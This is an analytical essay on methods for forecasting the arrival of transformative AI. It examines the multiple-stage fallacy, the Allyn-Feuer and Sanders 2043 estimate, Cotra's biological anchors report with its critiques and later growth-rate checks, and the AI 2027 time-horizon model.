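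Six stages at 70% each give 12%. The forecast that Silver regretted and the one that Silver would have defended are therefore only 20 percentage points apart at each stage. The longer the chain, the more such differences matter:

| Probability of each stage | Six stages | Ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 12% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% |

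Few people could say with any confidence whether an unfamiliar event has a 70% chance or a 90% chance. But when a forecast multiplies the probabilities of ten stages, the result is about 3% if each stage is given 70% and about 35% if each is given 90%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them. Yudkowsky objects that this procedure gives a low probability to almost anything, including things that later happened. Three separate errors contribute to the fallacy.

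One is a failure to condition. Each probability should assume that the earlier stages have happened, and a world where they have may be very different from the present one. A made-up example shows the size of the effect. AI progress is either easy or hard, with even odds. If it is easy, each of ten stages has a 90% chance; if it is hard, each has a 50% chance. Seen from the start, every stage has a 70% chance, and a forecaster who multiplies ten of those gets 2.8%. The correct answer is

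$$0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 17\%$$

which is six times as high. Each success is evidence that progress is easy, so the chance of the next stage climbs, from 70% for the first to 76% for the second and almost 90% for the tenth. Knowing the rule isn't enough to apply it well. Arbital suggests that people who merely imagine a surprising run of successes revise their views much less than people who watch it happen.

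People are also reluctant to give high probabilities. The market's 75% in March 2016 might have broken down into an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that the party convention would then nominate him. Without a market price to point to, 90% would have sounded rash, particularly to readers who know the research on overconfidence. But a forecaster who never goes above 80% can't give a ten-stage outcome more than 11%, whatever the evidence, so anyone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

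The remaining error is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Silver's final stage required Trump to survive a fight at the convention, but Trump arrived with enough delegates to avoid one.

### Kaufman's reply and the chain rule

Yudkowsky concluded that splitting an outcome into stages is a "doomed methodology". One especially bad example, he said, was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of later revival, will work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the original post had explained. Kaufman also said that there was effectively only one route to revival, because the main alternative, physical revival without scanning the brain into a computer, had less than a 0.1% chance. Finally, Kaufman denied looking for a low answer,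 having wanted cryonics to work and decided beforehand what probability would justify signing up.

Kaufman conceded two points. An earlier version had so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to 75%. It is also hard to imagine being in a world where several uncertain things have already gone right, and Kaufman accepts this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

On the mathematics Kaufman is plainly right. The chain rule of probability holds for any events whatever:

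$$P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_n \mid A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_{n-1})$$

Correlation between the stages doesn't invalidate it, because the conditional probabilities already take account of correlation. What the rule gives is the probability that all the stages happen. For the probability of the outcome $E$, a forecaster has to add the cases where some stage fails and $E$ happens anyway. If $S$ stands for all the stages happening, and that is enough to bring about $E$, then

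$$P(E) = P(S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(E \mid \text{not } S)$$

Suppose the chain gives a probability of 3%, and there is a 10% chance of reaching the outcome some other way if the chain breaks. The total probability is then almost 13%, and most of it comes from routes that the list of stages left out.

Kaufman cites conversion funnels as evidence that the method works in practice. Businesses estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something by estimating each step towards a purchase, and Kaufman says this does much better than guessing the overall rate. He gives no figures, and he asks readers for more examples of the method succeeding or failing. A business can also use data from thousands of past visitors to measure each step among those who reached it, so each rate is already conditional on the earlier steps. AI forecasters have no comparable sample of cases in which the first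 four stages towards advanced AI were complete.

The same mistakes in reverse make an outcome look too likely. Suppose a forecaster lists ten ways something could happen and gives each a 10% chance, because none seems negligible. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. With 1% for each, it would be under 10%. If the routes all depend on the same condition and succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is no higher than the chance for a single route. Kaufman describes a small version of this inconsistency, in which a person gives a 50% chance to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China. The last two estimates imply that the chance of war is above 50%, unless the two wars could only happen together. An argument that an outcome is likely because many routes lead to it therefore needs the same checking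 as an argument that an outcome is unlikely because it has many requirements.

### Ten stages to transformative AI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the method to AI timelines in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They stressed that this is a much higher bar than great progress in AI, or even than an AGI that surpasses people but costs too much. They listed ten conditions and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold.

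| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry makes cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
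| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The low figure for running costs is one of the probabilities in the chain, and it comes from its own chain of estimated quantities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ computer operations a second, or about a million per synapse. That much computing would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour at 2023 prices, so the cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Because early AGIs might need far less computing than a brain or far more, they average over a range from $10^{16}$ to $10^{25}$ operations a second.

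They anticipated the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy and discuss it in the paper. In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, they add that their forecast for chip production would have been much lower than 46% if they had not assumed success at the earlier stages. They also say that the final probability is small because they are uncertain about the future, as shown by their ten probabilities, which range from 16% to 95%. This is backwards, because a forecast of 0.4% amounts to 99.6% confidence that transformative AGI won't arrive by 2043. To justify that confidence, a forecaster has to be sure that every stage is necessary and that the middling probabilities don't just reflect ignorance.

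Several commenters in the forum discussion disputed that every stage was necessary. One objected that the case was "unnecessarily conjunctive", because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A developer whose algorithms are ten times as efficient needs a tenth of the chips, and a cleverer AI can manage with cruder robots. The commenter illustrated the objection with five bell-curve quantities. Their sum has a 1 in 2 chance of being above its average, but the chance that each is above its own average is 1 in 32. Conditional probabilities don't fix this, because the result is still the chance that all five are above average, and the question is about the sum. The commenter later acknowledged that the paper does let algorithms and computing costs trade off when it estimates the cost of running an AGI. That leaves it unclear what the separate 60% for algorithms measures, and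 the objection still applies to robots and chips.

Others found probabilities that weren't properly conditioned. The risk from war, for example, came largely from chip supply depending on Taiwan. But the war estimate is supposed to apply to a world in which chip production is growing massively, and Taiwan would matter less there. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and said that today's distribution of production might have swayed them. Self-driving cars raise a similar problem. Their slow progress served as evidence both that the algorithms aren't ready and that AI learns slowly from the real world. Yet by the paper's own figures, the cars' computers were also far too weak. As one commenter pointed out, any one of these would explain the slow progress, so the same delay can't fully support all of them.

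Driving also offers a check on the brain estimate. If driving takes about 1% of a human brain, the paper's figures imply $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ operations a second, but the cars then on the road used about $10^{14}$. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their wide range just about covers this difference and that the cars still drove worse than people in unfamiliar places. They accepted that the brain estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too high, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the running-cost stage. Even then the total stays below 1%, because that stage is multiplied by nine other numbers.

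Leaving out other routes to AGI matters more. One commenter proposed that if extreme events can derail progress, others can put it back on course, such as an international race to build AGI, an investment boom, or breakthroughs from an AGI too expensive for ordinary work. Giving each a 5% chance raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%, and even 1% each raises it to about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that they had left such events out and that including them was very reasonable. But the 14% deserves no more trust than the figure it replaces. Nearly all of it comes from the three round 5% figures, and the commenter granted that if AGI were decades off course, getting it back on course by 2043 would be difficult.

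### The ten stages in late 2026

The forecast has more than sixteen years left to run, so nobody can score it yet, but there is some evidence on its early stages. The rapid growth of time horizons and the success of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks both make the stages on algorithms and learning look more likely. On cost, a commenter noted in 2023 that GPT-4 could write for much less than $25 an hour, although writing is a small part of human work. The evidence on physical work is weaker. Even at operating a computer by sight, AI is far worse than it is at software tasks, which fits the paper's prediction that early AGIs would be uneven.

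Suppose we treat the first three stages as certain, which goes further than this evidence does, and leave the other seven unchanged. The total rises from 0.4% to about 10%. It can't go higher, because the numbers for the other seven stages (robots, chips and the five kinds of derailment) multiply to 10%.

But those seven numbers shouldn't stay the same. In the forum discussion, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they put the risk of derailment so high partly because they expected transformative AGI, if it came at all, to come close to the deadline, when a war or a depression could easily push it past 2043. If it could come early, they say, such events would be much less likely to stop it. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right that AI could replace a company's researchers as early as 2027, there would be many years to recover from a shock, and AI researchers could help with robots and chip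 production. A reader persuaded by that might guess 90% for each of the first three stages, 80% each for robots and chips, and 95% for avoiding each kind of derailment. Multiplying these ten guesses gives 36%, about 90 times the original forecast.

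## Choosing among a few guessed options: the biological anchors report

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten guesses because they thought every condition had to hold. A forecaster who thinks one of several hypotheses is right, but doesn't know which, takes a weighted average of their predictions instead. Readers tend to argue about the weights, which are plainly matters of opinion. They pay less attention to the list of hypotheses, although whoever writes it decides which possibilities get any probability and how finely to divide them.

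### How a list shapes the probabilities

The simplest way to weight a list is the principle of indifference, also called the principle of insufficient reason. If nothing is known about $K$ mutually exclusive options, each gets a probability of $1/K$. But the result depends on how the forecaster divides the possibilities. Suppose a milestone requires either a new kind of algorithm or just more computing. With two options, the new algorithm gets 50%. If the forecaster splits "more computing" into ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much, there are four options and the new algorithm gets 25%, even though there is no new evidence about algorithms.

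People tend towards equal weights even when they aren't applying the principle. As a result, the probability they give an event depends on how the question divides up the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found it in judgments of both separate events and continuous quantities. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

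*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a paper on how people judge probabilities, describes an example from an earlier study by Fox and Rottenstreich. Some people judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two options, yes or no. Others judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The event is the same, but the first group's answers leaned towards 1/2 and the second group's towards 1/7. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated that study's experiments with 603 Americans. They found this effect, called partition dependence, in most of the scenarios, though it was weaker than in the original, according to a summary from Peer Community In, a peer-review organisation.

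*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such a judgment as a mixture of real support for the event and an equal split. In symbols,

$$P = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

where $s$ is the probability the evidence supports and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull towards equality. If the evidence supports 10% and $\lambda$ is 0.3, a person who sees two options answers 22% and one who sees seven answers 11%. Giving a range doesn't remove the bias. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports it in people's upper and lower bounds as well.

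A list can also leave out the correct option. The usual precaution is to add "none of these", but people tend to give it too little probability. In a 1978 study by Fischhoff and colleagues, people estimated the probabilities of different reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed some causes from the list, only part of the probability of those causes went to "all other problems". Fox and Clemen connect this to partition dependence, since a catch-all is a single option however many possibilities it covers.

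### The six anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) relied on such a list to forecast transformative AI (TAI). Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had measured this, but the human brain is proof that some amount of computation is enough, so she estimated the requirement in six ways, each tied to a biological quantity.

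| Anchor | What it is based on | Median requirement, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, scaled up | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A roughly brain-sized neural network; each training example covers 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | As much computing per second, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
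| Medium-horizon network | Each example covers 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Each example covers 12 days to 32 years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second for a billion seconds, or $10^{24}$ in total. Machines learn less efficiently than children. The language model GPT-3, for instance, had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. Cotra therefore multiplied the total by about 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". She then ruled out amounts of computation that developers could already afford, which raised the median to $10^{28}$.

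For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's and that $10^{21}$ such creatures were alive at any time. Together they would perform $10^{25}$ operations a second for about $10^{16}$ seconds.

The three network anchors share a formula:

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

$F$ is the number of operations the AI performs to process one second of experience. Cotra put it at about $10^{16}$, ten times her estimate for the brain. $D$ is the number of training examples, which rises with the size of the network. $H$ is the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI, a research group, describes as roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the AI has made it better or worse. An AI that answers customers' calls might get useful feedback every few seconds, but if an AI is learning how to master new skills over months, a single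 example might last for months.

Effective horizon length concerns the feedback an AI needs in training, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that a trained AI can complete. Cotra considered every value from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. In the table, each step from one network anchor to the next raises the requirement about 3,000-fold.

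Dividing the horizons into three ranges was another "somewhat arbitrary" choice. Within each range, the report treats every tenfold increase as equally likely, which puts the median of the short range at 32 seconds. Someone who treated every second as equally likely would put it at about 500 seconds. Both could claim to follow the principle of indifference, so the principle gives no unique answer even within one anchor.

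### How Cotra set the weights

Cotra gave the anchors unequal weights. She began with a 90% chance that the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon network or one requiring less compute would be. She then gave 30% to the medium-horizon network, which she thought likeliest, and 35% in total to the three anchors requiring the least compute. That left 15% for the long-horizon network and 10% for the evolution anchor. Cotra said that someone else could defend a figure as low as about a third in place of her 80%.

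The 10% for "none of these" covers only requirements above the evolution anchor. If the requirement is that high, the calculation assumes transformative AI doesn't arrive this century.

At the low end, she gave no weight to requirements below $10^{23}$ operations, roughly the amount used to train AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft. She also reduced the weight on those between $10^{23}$ and $10^{27}$. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, so if a little more computing were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon network's.

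A method that needs little compute and resembles none of the six anchors therefore gets no probability of its own. But Cotra reads the anchors broadly: if some unforeseen method needs $10^{31}$ operations, she counts that as a success for the short-horizon anchor, whether or not the method looks like the one she described. This makes the list more complete, but it also weakens the link to biology, because the anchors become overlapping ranges of compute and the biological reasoning serves mainly to decide where those ranges fall.

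### From operations to a date

The remaining step is to estimate when a developer could afford the computing. As Epoch AI explains, the forecast combines three trends:

- The price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- The efficiency of algorithms doubles every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

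The result is about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

A much simpler calculation gets close to the same date. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, the three trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year. The largest training runs of 2020 used about $10^{23}$ operations, and the medium-horizon network needs $3 \times 10^{34}$. That is a gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

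$$\frac{11.5}{\log_{10} 2.5} \approx 29 \text{ years}$$

This gives 2049. The full model also includes a rapid rise in spending before 2025 and a slowdown when spending reaches its limit, but the median comes mostly from dividing a distance by a speed.

### What happens when the weights change

The median hardly depends on the exact weights. The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon network have 35% of the weight, and those that require more, together with "none of these", also have 35%. If each anchor stands for a single number, the median requirement is the medium-horizon network's, and changing it would take a shift of 15 percentage points of weight in either direction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has followed the forecast since its early years, reports in his review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that dropping all the other anchors barely changes the model's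 estimates.

Changing the list of options has more effect. Three of the six anchors are versions of one idea, a network about the size of a brain. If we reserve 10% for "none of these" and apply the principle of indifference to the six anchors, each gets 15%. If we apply it instead to the four ideas (lifetime, network, genome and evolution), each idea gets 22.5%, which leaves 7.5% for each of the three network anchors.

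| | Cotra's weights | Six equal anchors | Four equal ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the lifetime anchor | 5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Anchor at the median | Medium-horizon network | Medium-horizon network | Genome |
| Weight on evolution or more | 20% | 25% | 32.5% |

Regrouping the anchors into four ideas lowers the median requirement tenfold, which brings the date forward by only two and a half years at 2.5-fold annual growth. But it also raises the probability that the lifetime anchor is right from Cotra's 5% to more than 20%. That probability depends heavily on how the modeller draws up the list, and it matters more than the median to people who worry about AI arriving early.

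Putting all the weight on a single anchor moves the date much further. Epoch AI projected the growth of training runs without any improvement in algorithms and found that they would reach the anchor that requires the least compute around August 2030, but would reach all six only in the 2070s. The biological anchors report also includes conservative and aggressive settings, which change other inputs as well. The median is about 2090 under the conservative settings and 2040 under the aggressive ones. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% and 45% respectively, compared with 18% for the best guess.

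### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that such estimates tell us almost nothing about dates, however the options are weighted. His main reason was that brains and computers use computation differently, so knowing how much a brain uses doesn't help unless we know how efficiently an AI will use it. The same is true of other resources, such as power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that advanced AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

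Cotra addresses that problem by estimating the requirement for 2020 methods. Yudkowsky replied that the first successful method would probably be different. If AGI arrived in 2040, he expected it to use a method nobody yet knew. If it arrived in 2025, it might use a known method, but then the biological estimate would have been wrong.

He also rejected the fallback position that the estimate at least sets a rough upper limit. It sets one only if the known methods would succeed given enough computing, and he expected GPT-style networks to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

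Yudkowsky's last argument was about the forecast date. According to Platt's law, a half-joking rule, people always forecast strong AI about 30 years ahead, and the 2020 report's median was 2050. He took this match as a sign that the model had enough adjustable inputs to produce whatever date felt reasonable.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the forecast doesn't require today's methods to be the ones that produce AI. He argued that by the time developers can afford to train an enormous network by brute force, somebody will probably have succeeded that way or found something cheaper. On this reading, the model gives a rough latest date for AI, and a new kind of algorithm would only bring it sooner. Karnofsky thought a method similar to GPT's was a strong candidate to work at that scale.

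On Platt's law, he pointed out that using the model doesn't commit anyone to a forecast of 30 years. His own median was 40 years, while several people he knew had used the same analysis to reach medians of 15 years or less. He conceded that the report contains no strong argument to change the minds of people who expect AI soon for other reasons.

The reply about upper limits has some merit, but it doesn't support the median. If 2050 is a soft upper limit, the central forecast should be earlier. Cotra saw reasons to expect an earlier date, but she also saw reasons for delay, such as a shortage of suitable training data. She made a judgment outside the calculation that these roughly offset each other, and treated the output as a central estimate. She admitted that she was mentally combining many different considerations.

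The spread of medians shows that the model doesn't always give 30 years, but it supports Yudkowsky's complaint about adjustable inputs. If careful readers can get anything from 15 to 40 years out of the same model, the answer depends largely on their own views. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, jacob_cannell, worried that although people can put their own numbers into the model, most will just look at the default median, which spreads probability over anchors with little basis in engineering.

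Events since then have gone against Yudkowsky's view of the technology. GPT-style networks kept improving well beyond GPT-3, and Alexander finds no change of method as large as the break Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky did better on the date. He had argued that AI would arrive before 2050 whether existing methods succeeded quickly or researchers had to look for better ones. So far the existing methods have done well, and most current forecasts put AI far earlier than 2050.

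### Nostalgebraist's objection

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected to the model's speed of progress. According to Alexander, he argued that the whole model depended on the single assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. If it does, developers will eventually have enough computing power for anything, even a simulation of evolution, and the anchors only determine how long that will take.

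Alexander thinks this proves little, because every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth. But a meteor strike is unlikely, whereas in 2020 it was unclear whether computing would keep getting cheaper at the same rate. If the price halves every 2.5 years, it takes 50 years to fall by a factor of a million, so the model's limit has almost no effect on its estimated chance of transformative AI by 2050.

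Nostalgebraist argued more broadly that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs, and that its author may have spent the least effort on those. He gave the forecast of algorithmic progress as another example, almost as an aside. Cotra had written that she did very little research into it and spent less time on it than on any other main component. Nostalgebraist objected only to how she had divided her time, not to her candour about it.

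### What happened to the growth rate

By 2026 there was enough data to check the forecast growth rates, and Alexander compares them with Epoch AI's later estimates, which John Crox had collected in a 2025 assessment of a related model. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The forecasts of spending and computing prices were fairly close. The largest error was in algorithms, which became about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times.

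The expected figure came mainly from a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computing six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Alexander quotes Cotra's reasons for assuming slower progress. Researchers had a well-defined image-recognition test to aim at, but they couldn't work directly on reducing the computing needed for transformative AI because it didn't exist. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

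Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with few large improvements left to find, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room to improve.

Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers on the report, had hinted at this in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay by comparing old and new chess programs. Modern software would have cut the spending on computing needed to win the 1995 computer championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware by a factor of far more than 1,000. Software mattered much more for reaching the standard of 2015, however, because no affordable amount of computing would bring the old programs up to that level. How much progress comes from algorithms therefore depends on the level of performance used to measure it.

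Alexander puts the whole distance at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a growth factor of $g$ a year, covering it takes $12/\log_{10} g$ years. The forecast growth factor was 3.6 a year, including 1.3 from algorithmic progress, so everything else was expected to grow 2.8-fold a year. The date can therefore be recalculated with one factor corrected at a time.

| Assumption about growth | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
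|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Algorithms improve at the AlexNet rate | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra's decision to assume slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured cost about four years. Relying on an unrepresentative task cost another five. (The 22 years would end in 2042, a decade before the report's median, because the report has slower growth from 2025.)

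The choice of anchor makes less difference when growth is fast. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers starting in 2020 would reach the lifetime anchor after 9 years and the evolution anchor after 32. At the observed rate of 10.7-fold, they would take 5 and 17 years, so all six anchors fall between 2025 and 2037 even though they span thirteen orders of magnitude.

Alexander concludes that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. That holds for the simple calculation but probably not for the full model, which also limits how far algorithms can improve, to a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon network. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, they reach that limit in just over six years, and the remaining gain has to come from cheaper computing and higher spending. A total gain of twelve orders of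 magnitude then takes about 20 years instead of 13. The limit was also a judgment, and it hardly mattered at the original growth rate.

### Davidson's model and Crox's rerun

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, which presents a model that builds on Cotra's. The model keeps effective compute as the measure of progress. Its milestone is AGI, which the report defines as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

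Davidson's model mainly adds feedback. As AI automates more tasks, it attracts investment and takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up further progress. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But Davidson, too, greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

Crox reran the model in 2025 with two inputs changed and got a date of about 2030. Alexander attributes this result to just one of the changes, replacing the old growth figures with Epoch AI's. That change alone moved the model's central date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034.

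The other change was to assume that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Systems that capable would need less further progress to reach full automation, so Crox cut the effective compute required for it about 5,000-fold. This change alone gave 2032, and the two together gave late 2028. Crox's average over faster and slower scenarios was 2030.

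Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. So five years of better measurements accounted for only part of the shift to 2030, and the rest depended on a new guess.

### A sound method or an overconfident forecast

Alexander is fairly generous to the biological anchors report. Cotra was right that progress would come largely from more computing and would be smooth enough to measure, which many critics doubted. The anchors were guesses, but the high and low ones roughly cancelled out, and one badly wrong input caused most of the error. Alexander can't tell whether the anchors cancelled out because the method worked as intended or by luck.

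The median is steady partly because the weights put equal probability on either side of the medium-horizon network. That balance doesn't show that the middle option is correct, and nobody knows yet whether it is. Alexander argues that METR's results already rule out the anchor based on seconds, because AI can do tasks that take people hours and is still not AGI. But his argument treats effective horizon length as if it were METR's time horizon. Cotra expected that some skills learned from short examples would carry over to longer tasks, so an AI that can work for hours may still have learned mostly from short ones.

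Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so there is also no outcome to compare the forecast with. People who say that 2050 was twenty years too late are comparing it with other forecasts. We can check the growth rate, though, and it was badly wrong.

The less generous reading is that a careful forecaster should have allowed for such an error. Cotra gave the requirement a wide distribution but used single values for the growth of its main drivers. According to Alexander, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made this criticism about two years after the report. He thought the model was overconfident because it treated the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms as fixed trends, and he correctly expected algorithms to improve faster. A formal sensitivity analysis might have shown that these inputs were crucial.

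Treating each anchor as a single number again gives a rough estimate of the effect. At 3.6-fold growth, effective compute reaches only the lifetime anchor by 2032, so the chance of having enough by then is 5%. At 10.7-fold growth, it reaches the four lowest anchors, and the chance is 65%. A modeller who had given the faster rate a one-in-four chance would have arrived at 20%, four times the original figure, without changing any anchor or weight.

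The overconfidence is therefore the more serious fault. A forecast can get one input wrong and still be useful if its range allows for the error, but this one gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Cotra had said that the forecast of algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least, but her probabilities did not reflect that doubt.

The model's structure was more useful than its date, because Cotra published the inputs separately and others could find the faulty one and replace it. The anchors should soon be testable too. If effective compute has kept growing about 10.7-fold a year, developers passed the lifetime anchor's median in 2025 without producing transformative AI, and they will reach the short-horizon network's median in about 2028 and the medium-horizon network's in about 2031.

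## Choosing the shape of the growth curve: the AI 2027 timelines model

The biological anchors report was wrong mainly about how fast effective compute would grow. In the AI 2027 timelines model, the hardest choice was the shape of the growth curve, because METR had measured the time horizons of only 11 AI systems and very different curves fit those measurements. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains how the model works. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch added their own estimates.

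The milestone, a superhuman coder, is reached when a company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must also do the coding that AI research involves 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast its arrival in two ways. The time-horizon model extends METR's trend until AI reaches a required horizon. The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from the date when AI is expected to master a set of research tasks, then adds the months needed for everything those tasks leave out. The forecasters then adjust the results for politics, the economy and other factors the models omit.

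| Median and 80% interval | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In the AXRP interview, Lifland explains that the scenario's date came from the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median was roughly 2027 when the team began writing in 2024, and not from these models. The timelines forecast came later and mainly set out the team's reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The match between the scenario and the models is therefore not independent support for 2027, because both reflect some of the same opinions.

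### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The time-horizon model is the simpler of the two and has drawn most of the criticism. It has six steps.

1. **Starting point.** The 80% time horizon begins at 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every simulated run uses exactly this value.
2. **Threshold.** Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people who set the human times were not top experts, so Lifland raised the requirement on METR's scale to 10 years, with an 80% interval of one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was only 1.5 months. (These are working months and years.)
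3. **Doubling time.** METR's trend showed doublings every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024, and another coding benchmark suggested 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months, with an interval of 2.5 to 9.
4. **Shape.** The weights on exponential, superexponential and subexponential growth were 45%, 45% and 10% for Lifland and 50%, 40% and 10% for Jurkovic. In the superexponential case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the subexponential case 10% more.
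5. **Cost and secrecy.** The model adds about 4 months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about 1.2 months because companies have better systems than they release.
6. **Help from AI.** The remaining time shrinks because AI increasingly speeds up the research that improves it.

The effect of the shape is easy to see with the median inputs. Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes 16.3 doublings, and going to 1.5 months takes about 10. Before the last two steps, the waiting times are:

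| Shape of growth | To Lifland's 10 years | To Jurkovic's 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 37 months | 29 months |
| Exponential | 73 months | 45 months |
| Subexponential | 168 months | 72 months |

Lifland's threshold for the milestone is about 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but on the superexponential curve this changes the forecast by only eight months. With Lifland's threshold, switching to the exponential curve delays the milestone by three years.

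For the sixth step, the model multiplies the speed of algorithmic research by a factor $v$. This factor starts at about 1.1 and, with Lifland's inputs, reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. If $x$ is the fraction of the distance already covered, the published code calculated

$$v = 1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{x}$$

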